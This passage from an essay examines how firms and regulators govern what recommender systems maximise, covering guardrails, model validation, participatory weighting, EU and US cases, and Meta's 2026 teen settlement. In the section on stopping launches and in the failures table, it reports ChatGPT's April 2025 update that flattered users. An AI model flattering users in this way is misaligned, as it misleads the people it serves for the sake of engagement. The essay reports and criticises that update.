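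The 42 per cent in Rydberg's title is hard to interpret because the article describes it in two ways. Rydberg first says that Spotify rolled these experiments back after guardrails detected harm, but later says that they either failed to improve their target or made something else worse. The second description includes experiments that had no effect, and no guardrail is needed to stop those. Spotify also sells the software it uses for these tests, and Rydberg does not compare it with a similar company that works without guardrails.

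Guardrails also miss harm that builds up slowly. Ten changes that each lower reorders by 0.15 per cent would all stay within the app's limit, but together they would lower reorders by about 1.5 per cent. A year-long holdback group would reveal the total.

### Stopping a launch without a number

OpenAI launched its April 2025 ChatGPT update despite its testers' unease. At the time, only safety tests could formally block a launch, and OpenAI used its newer tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It later pledged to let such concerns block a launch, but a pledge made after one failure is weak evidence that the practice works.

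An outright veto could block many good updates. Suppose 5 per cent of updates are harmful, and testers object to 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 20 per cent of the others. A firm that obeyed every objection would cancel nearly five good updates for each harmful one. It would lose much less if objectors could only delay a launch while someone ran a specific test. In the grocery app, the head of customer support might hear that people can no longer find milk and ask for two weeks to investigate.

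### Independent validation in banks

American banks have the most developed version of an outside check. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators in April, replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, known as SR 11-7. Under the revised guidance, both the design and the results of a model should face "effective challenge" from people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

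A validator examines the assumptions behind a model, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and checks that it keeps working as conditions change. In the grocery app, a data scientist from another department might find that the entire fall in reorders came from people who do a full weekly shop. If these shoppers place a fifth of all reorders, their reorders fell by 2 per cent.

The result depends on how much the validator may question. A validator who took the hospital score's target as given would have approved the score. The bank guidance includes key modelling choices in the review, but it defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, so a validator might pay little attention to harm that doesn't cost the bank money.

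The guidance is now a weak tool for making a reluctant firm act. It states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also lets a bank use a model before validation, with extra controls, if the business need is urgent. The regulators cite fifteen years of experience but do not report how many bad models validators stopped.

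### Choosing weights with the people affected

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit, build a system with the people who would use it. The organisation matches shops' surplus food with charities, and volunteers deliver it. Its staff wanted to spread donations more fairly without making the drives much longer, but did not know how to balance the two.

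The researchers asked staff, volunteers, donors and recipient charities to choose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, size and past donations. A program learned from 40 to 50 of these choices how much weight each person gave to each factor. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then picked whichever of the two models, learned or written, represented them better. Ten of the 15 who finished picked the learned model. One man kept his own rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though they predicted his choices with 76 per cent accuracy and the learned model reached 90 per cent.

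For each donation, every person's model ranks all the charities, and the system adds up the votes. With three charities, a charity gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place. Participants gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 to recipients, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Suppose the staff models rank the charities A, B, C and all the others rank them B, A, C. Charity A then gets 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 points and B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154, so B wins even though the staff models, which have the most votes, rank A first.

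Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations. Human dispatchers had sent about 5 per cent of the donations to the half of the charities that received least, and the system would have sent that half about 20 per cent. *WeBuildAI* also reports that more food would have gone to poorer areas, while the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results come from a simulation, in which no volunteer could refuse a trip and no charity could turn food away. Building the models also showed the staff that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mostly about short drives.

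The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers reasoned that these people knew little about how the service ran, and the non-profit had no contact details for them, so charity staff represented their interests. Something similar happened with a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the "external stakeholders" in the official record were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The record does not list the views of affected families among those the designers considered. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) concludes that such projects have no common principles, so calling a project "participatory" does little to show who had a vote.

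A business would find the method harder to use. 412 Food Rescue wanted help with a trade-off, but a firm that gives customers and suppliers votes may lose profit. The system also took about five seconds per donation, which is far too slow for a feed, although a firm could use the votes to set fixed weights in advance. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of being consulted if nothing changes as a result.

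Controls for individual users cost the firm less but usually have less effect. If 3 per cent of the grocery app's customers, all of them typical, switched on an option to see their usual items first, the fall in reorders would shrink only from 0.4 to 0.39 per cent. It could shrink more if the option attracts the customers whom the new ranking annoys. Instagram's break reminder shows how little a control may achieve when it is off by default.

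### Adding editorial aims to a news feed

Newspaper editors usually have views about what readers should see, but a recommender trained on clicks takes no account of them. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a way to add such aims without retraining the model. Editors set a target share for each category of article. The system then multiplies each article's predicted chance of a click by

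target share of its category ÷ current share of its category

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, an editor might want less entertainment and more news.

| | Current share | Target share | Multiplier | One reader's prediction | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment article | 40% | 25% | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| News article | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
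| Sports article | 40% | 45% | 1.125 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The news article moves to the top for this reader, but a keen enough entertainment fan would still see entertainment first. Another setting controls how strongly the new predictions are blended with the old ones. At half strength the entertainment article stays first, 0.41 to 0.38, and the news article overtakes it once the strength passes about 0.59. An editor can understand and argue about a target of 30 per cent news more easily than a weight of −43.2.

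Kruse and colleagues tested the method on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Click predictions improved slightly when the method moved recommendations towards the mix of articles that editors had made available, but generally got worse when it moved them towards equal shares for every category. The method brought readers' top-ten lists only modestly closer to the editors' mix. On a standard measure, the average distance fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, whereas an older method called CaliRec reduced it to 0.50. No readers saw the new lists, so the study cannot show whether they would have read more news or left.

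### Who decides on the grocery change

If the grocery app adopted all these practices, it could divide the decisions like this.

| Decision | Who makes it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and metrics | Head of product, as objective owner | An easy weekly shop, judged partly by 28-day reorders |
| Target variable | Data scientists propose it and the owner approves it | Products that people buy again |
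| Limit on reorders | Owner and analysts, before the test | A fall of no more than 0.2% |
| Reading the test | An analyst outside the ranking team | A fall of 0.4%, so the launch stops |
| Delay without figures | Head of customer support | Two weeks to look into complaints about milk |
| Independent check | A data scientist who reports to another manager | The fall comes from weekly shoppers |
| Share of staple foods on the first page | Owner, after votes by customers and suppliers | 40% |
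| Own page | Each customer | An option to show usual items first |
| Waiver of the limit | Chief operating officer, whose bonus does not depend on orders | Refused in writing |
| Record of the change | Product manager | An entry in the Reward Report's log |

The chief operating officer refuses a waiver because losing weekly shoppers would hurt the app most. If the fall in reorders had come from people who order once a year, a waiver might have been reasonable. The ranking team can move the impulse products below customers' usual items and test again. If reorders then fall by 0.1 per cent, the new version can launch. But with a standard error of 0.16 points, the true fall could still be as large as 0.4 per cent, so the company should keep a holdback group.

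### The documented failures

The table compares these practices with ten failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Practice most likely to detect it | Had staff objected? | Who had the power to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital score predicted cost instead of illness | Target check on medical records | Not on record | The vendor, which was willing to change |
| Facebook's weights on comments and reshares | Guardrail on users' ratings of their feeds | Yes | Zuckerberg, who put MSI first |
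| Facebook's weight on "angry" | Target check on what such posts contained | Yes | The ranking team, which took nearly three years to cut it to 0 |
| Instagram's break reminder, off by default | Written goal for how many teenagers it should reach | Yes | Managers above the well-being team |
| Meta's limit on the cost of removing scam adverts | None needed, as Meta had estimated the harm | Yes | Meta's leadership, which denies that the limit was firm |
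| Google's targets for queries | Independent validation of the metric | Yes | The head of search, who largely won |
| Amazon's reported use of profit in search tests | Written list of metrics for approving changes | Yes, according to former staff | Managers, some of whom wanted the change |
| Zillow's raised offers | Upper limit on the share of owners who accept | Not on record before the losses | Executives |
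| RealPage's advice to rival landlords | None, as the software did what its marketing promised | Not on record | Courts and regulators |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Test for sycophancy, or testers' power to delay | Yes, though accounts differ on how clearly | OpenAI's managers, who launched it anyway |

Some measures should have an upper limit as well as a lower one, as Zillow's home buying shows. An employee said that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 per cent, and that nobody slowed the buying, according to Inman (2021). A high acceptance rate is a sign of overpaying, so a rule that paused purchases above 60 per cent might have limited the losses. A team of property experts had once vetted the offers, but Zillow reduced the team's role to send offers out faster, BloombergQuint reports.

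In seven of the ten cases, staff had objected before the firm changed course. This supports the claim that the main problem at several firms was that staff who knew what was wrong lacked the authority to fix it, rather than that nobody knew. The cases do not show how common this is, because all seven rely on leaks, lawsuits or insiders, which are the sources that record objections. An audit of medical records, for example, would not reveal an engineer's warning to the vendor.

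The claim also needs a qualification, because somebody had authority in every case. Most of the people who objected could not stop the decision, and the people who could stop it either disagreed with the objections or had other priorities. Anna Stepanov's warning about reshares reached Zuckerberg, who already owned the objective in practice, so naming him as its owner in a document would have changed nothing.

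An owner's feedback may be enough to make staff set a proposal aside, without an outright refusal. Facebook staff presented Zuckerberg with a way to limit "manufactured virality", the tactic of reposting material that has already spread widely. After his feedback they "deprioritized" the work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact", according to internal documents described by TIME. Monika Bickert, Facebook's policy chief, has denied that the company puts or has put engagement before safety (Fortune, 2021).

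Giving objectors more power works best when the owner would later agree with them. OpenAI called its launch decision wrong within about a week, so a delay would have served its interests. Meta's leaders had chosen to reduce scam adverts only gradually, so a safety team with a veto would have been blocking what its employer wanted, and the employer could have taken the veto away. RealPage's customers were paying it for higher rents, so none of these practices would have helped tenants unless somebody outside the company imposed them.

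### What the practices cost

A 28-day limit makes every test last at least 28 days. A team that can run only one test at a time would complete 13 a year instead of 26 two-week tests, and good changes would reach customers later. The delay matters more now that AI has made software quicker to write. In Rydberg's example, a team that used to release 10 features a quarter now releases 40. If half make the product worse, the number of harmful features rises from 5 to 20, so checks become more valuable, but they also become the main thing slowing the team down.

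Reviewers can also make an objective worse. A committee that lacks the expertise to judge a metric tends to prefer one that is familiar or easy to defend in public. The education analyst's colleagues preferred the familiar measure of engagement, and Facebook's team considered how easy its choice would be to defend in public when it set the weight on "angry".

Guardrails can also limit fixes to a product that would reduce revenue. Under Airbnb's rules, any significant fall in revenue triggers a review, while other metrics may fall by a set amount first. Horwitz (2025) reported a more direct example, in which Meta limited how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost the company.

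This can happen without anyone intending it, because a test compares each change with the current product. Suppose the grocery app had launched its new ranking and a team later proposed to undo it. The reversal would reduce orders in the same session by about 2 per cent. If the company's guardrail allowed a fall of no more than 0.5 per cent, it would block the repair unless the chief operating officer waived the limit.

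## Laws, verdicts and settlements that reach the objective

When a firm's leaders want to keep an objective that harms other people, change has to come from outside the firm. A legislature or court can require disclosure of the objective, restrict the data the system uses, limit the resulting harm, or set what the firm may maximise. Rules on disclosure, data and harm are now common in Europe and the United States, but hardly any govern what a ranking may maximise, and the objective usually stays the same, as it did under the RealPage judgment.

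### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they need not publish the weights. In the earlier two-post example, changing the weight on hiding from −1 to −10 moves post A above the annoying post B, yet the company could truthfully say in both cases that it ranks posts by predicted clicks, comments and hides.

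Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The article does not specify what this version should maximise, so a list of the day's most-clicked posts, the same for everyone, would qualify.

According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, Meta has offered an optional chronological feed in the EU for years, with no measurable evidence that it has made young users more satisfied or better off. But if few people choose the feed, it could help those who do without changing the average.

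Articles 34 and 35 come closest to regulating the objective. At least once a year, these large services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to children and to mental well-being, and consider how their recommenders contribute. They must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing the recommender. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of $200 billion could be fined up to $12 billion. But each company writes its own assessment and chooses its own measures, and the Commission can object only if it finds them inadequate.

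### The Commission's cases on addictive design

TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in 2024, gave people points for watching videos. The European Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. This removed an incentive to watch but did not affect the ranking of videos.

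In a larger case, over TikTok's main app, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that the app's addictive design breaches the act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. Companies can reply or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission had opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024, over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

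If TikTok were ordered to adapt its recommender, it would still have to decide what the recommender should maximise. It might keep maximising watch time and add a penalty for long videos after midnight.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law meant to cover addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act could not yet bind any company in December 2026.

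### American state laws on feeds

In 2024 California and New York passed laws against showing children "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Despite the name, both laws define such a feed mainly by the data it uses. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or orders posts by users based on information about the viewer or their device. A feed that used a child's past activity to find the most educational posts could need a parent's consent, while a site-wide list of the posts that provoked the most comments would not.

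New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California's law has been in court since soon after it passed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the part that hides the number of likes from children. The court also ruled that Meta would have to take part itself in any challenge to how the feed limits apply to its services, as Meta explains in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed that November. In September 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) described the challenges to such state laws as pending, with mixed results so far.

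### The Los Angeles and New Mexico cases

In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta on consecutive days. The jury in Los Angeles awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and Google, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and Google the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that the company had been negligent in its "design or operation" and that this was a substantial factor in harming her.

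A jury awarding damages in this way does not have to say what a better design would maximise. Meta and Google both disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)).

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled young users about risks. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. A judge then held a second trial on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with the public's rights.

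In August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that they were, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Meta's experts had testified that studies do not establish that social media causes mental illness. The judge considered the experts' approach too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole.

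Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, also testified about what else Meta could maximise. He suggested that Meta pursue educational goals, safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. The judge included this testimony in the findings but largely adopted Meta's own proposals on addictive use.

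The judge gave two main reasons for leaving features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to lawmakers. The court had authority only over Meta, so an order could have damaged the company unreasonably while its rivals kept the same features. An order might also have conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech or with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

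Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as the pollution.

One part of the order restricts the ranking directly by barring Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to them. The evidence showed that Instagram's recommender treated an adult's interest in children's accounts like any other interest. The system must now leave minors' accounts out of those adults' recommendations however high the predicted engagement, but it still maximises the same objective.

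The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, in addition to the jury's penalty. PBS News reports that the order also limits under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours of use a month, about three hours a day, and that Meta said it would appeal.

### The terms of Meta's settlement

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial in Oakland began, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions and make comparable payments.

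The table draws on the official list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and on clauses quoted by EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the deal.

| Subject | Main terms for users under 18 | What the terms affect |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook unless a parent changes it; one hour if rivals accept similar terms | Time spent |
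| Night use | No access except to messages from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent changes it; 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals accept similar terms | Time spent |
| Notifications | Off by default at night and during school hours | Prompts to return |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | What users see about a post |
| Feed | An option to see posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order | The ranking, for those who switch |
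| Unsuitable content | Meta must keep limiting teenagers' exposure to it | Which posts the ranking may show |
| Data on under-13s | Meta may keep some to build its age checks, but not for "algorithmic optimization" | Data available to the ranking |
| Auditor | Access to raw data and internal documents | Checks on compliance |

These terms do not limit what Meta's ranking may maximise. The phrase "algorithmic optimization" appears only in the clause on children who should not have accounts. Meta may still rank posts by predicted engagement for a 15-year-old who keeps the default feed. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) also concludes that Meta can still use behavioural data to keep people on its apps.

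The time limit does weaken Meta's incentive to increase the time teenagers spend on its apps. Suppose three teenagers would otherwise use the apps for 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day, and a new ranking would raise each figure by 10 per cent. Without a limit, total use would rise by 34 minutes. With a limit of 120 minutes, it would rise by only 14, from 260 to 274, because the heaviest user would already be at the limit. Meta would still gain from the other two.

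The limit also creates a new incentive to steer teenagers to longer videos, because videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. A ranking that did this could increase total viewing without using up their allowance.

### Criticism of the default feed

Several critics argue that the states did not change the most important feature. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law said the deal does not disrupt personalisation, which Jain considers the main driver of Meta's business (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director, compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, according to Fortune (2026).

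The optional feed will probably do little to change this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that Meta has to remind teenagers of the option only four times a year, and that some of Meta's optional safety tools have reached fewer than 2 per cent of users. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that the option covers only the home feed, and that many users dislike chronological order. Rosenblat would have preferred to let people choose the topics and accounts that shape their recommendations.

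EPIC proposes that everyone's default be a similar feed, based only on preferences users have expressed. That would come closer to setting a new objective. But in the Twitter audit, a feed based on stated preferences showed readers fewer posts by their political opponents, so EPIC's proposal may also cause problems.

Supporters reply that the new limits apply by default and that Meta had long declined to adopt many of them. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the settlement includes many of the protections the group had fought for. Both sides can be right, because time limits and overnight blocks can help a teenager sleep regardless of what the ranking maximises.

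The settlement payments are unlikely to change the objective of Meta's ranking. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calculates that $17 billion over ten years comes to about ten days of Meta's profit each year. Even a much larger sum might not alter the ranking, because Meta owes the guaranteed payments whether teenagers' engagement rises or falls. A charge tied to use, such as a fee for each hour after midnight, would give its engineers a reason to reduce that use.

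The auditor could learn a good deal about Meta's objective but has little power to change it. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. The public will see only summaries. An auditor might therefore discover that a new ranking increases compulsive use and be unable to stop it, as long as Meta keeps to the agreed limits.

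### Free speech and ranking

Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls it "jawboning", meaning that officials pressured Meta into accepting limits on speech that they could not have imposed by law. The settlement is voluntary, according to its text, but Meta had warned that the litigation could make it liable for as much as $1.4 trillion. Kosseff adds that Meta should not be able to sign away its users' rights. EFF objects that age checks threaten anonymity for adults as well as teenagers, and that attorneys general could press Meta to hide information about sexual health.

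The argument is strongest for like counts, since a federal court has already blocked a similar rule in California. But Meta is rich, has good lawyers, and gained from the deal. It avoided a verdict and further damaging testimony, and the states now have a financial reason to seek similar limits on its rivals. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson it was unclear whether even people whose speech the settlement restricts could challenge it.

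These objections mostly concern age checks, content rules and like counts, because the settlement does not regulate the default ranking. The dispute over ranking continues in cases like Meta's challenge to the California law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what its feed contains, because those choices give the feed, in the court's words, "a particular expressive quality". But the majority expressly did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying any content standards of the platform's own.

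A court may have to decide whether a ranking formula such as 1 × chance of a click + 5 × chance of a comment counts as expression. A platform that moves insults down because it disapproves of them is making an editorial choice, and it has a stronger claim to be speaking than one that promotes whatever people watch longest. Feeds usually do both, so a law that restricted only the engagement terms would require a court to separate them from the editorial ones.

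### Writing a rule for the objective

If a legislature banned predicted engagement from the ranking score, a platform could instead rank posts by how users would probably answer a satisfaction survey. But if its team then tested ten versions of the survey and kept the one that most increased time on the app, it would still be selecting for engagement. Amazon reportedly did something similar with profit in its product search. An effective rule would have to cover launch decisions and managers' targets as well as the ranking score.

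A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, whichever layer of the objective causes it, without specifying a formula. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor, told Hendrix after an hour with the text that the settlement contains no such duty. The Kids Online Safety Act, which was pending in the US Senate in August 2026, does contain one, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement*.

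But someone must then establish what caused the harm and which precautions would have been reasonable. In New Mexico, doing this for one company took a seven-week jury trial and a further three weeks before a judge.
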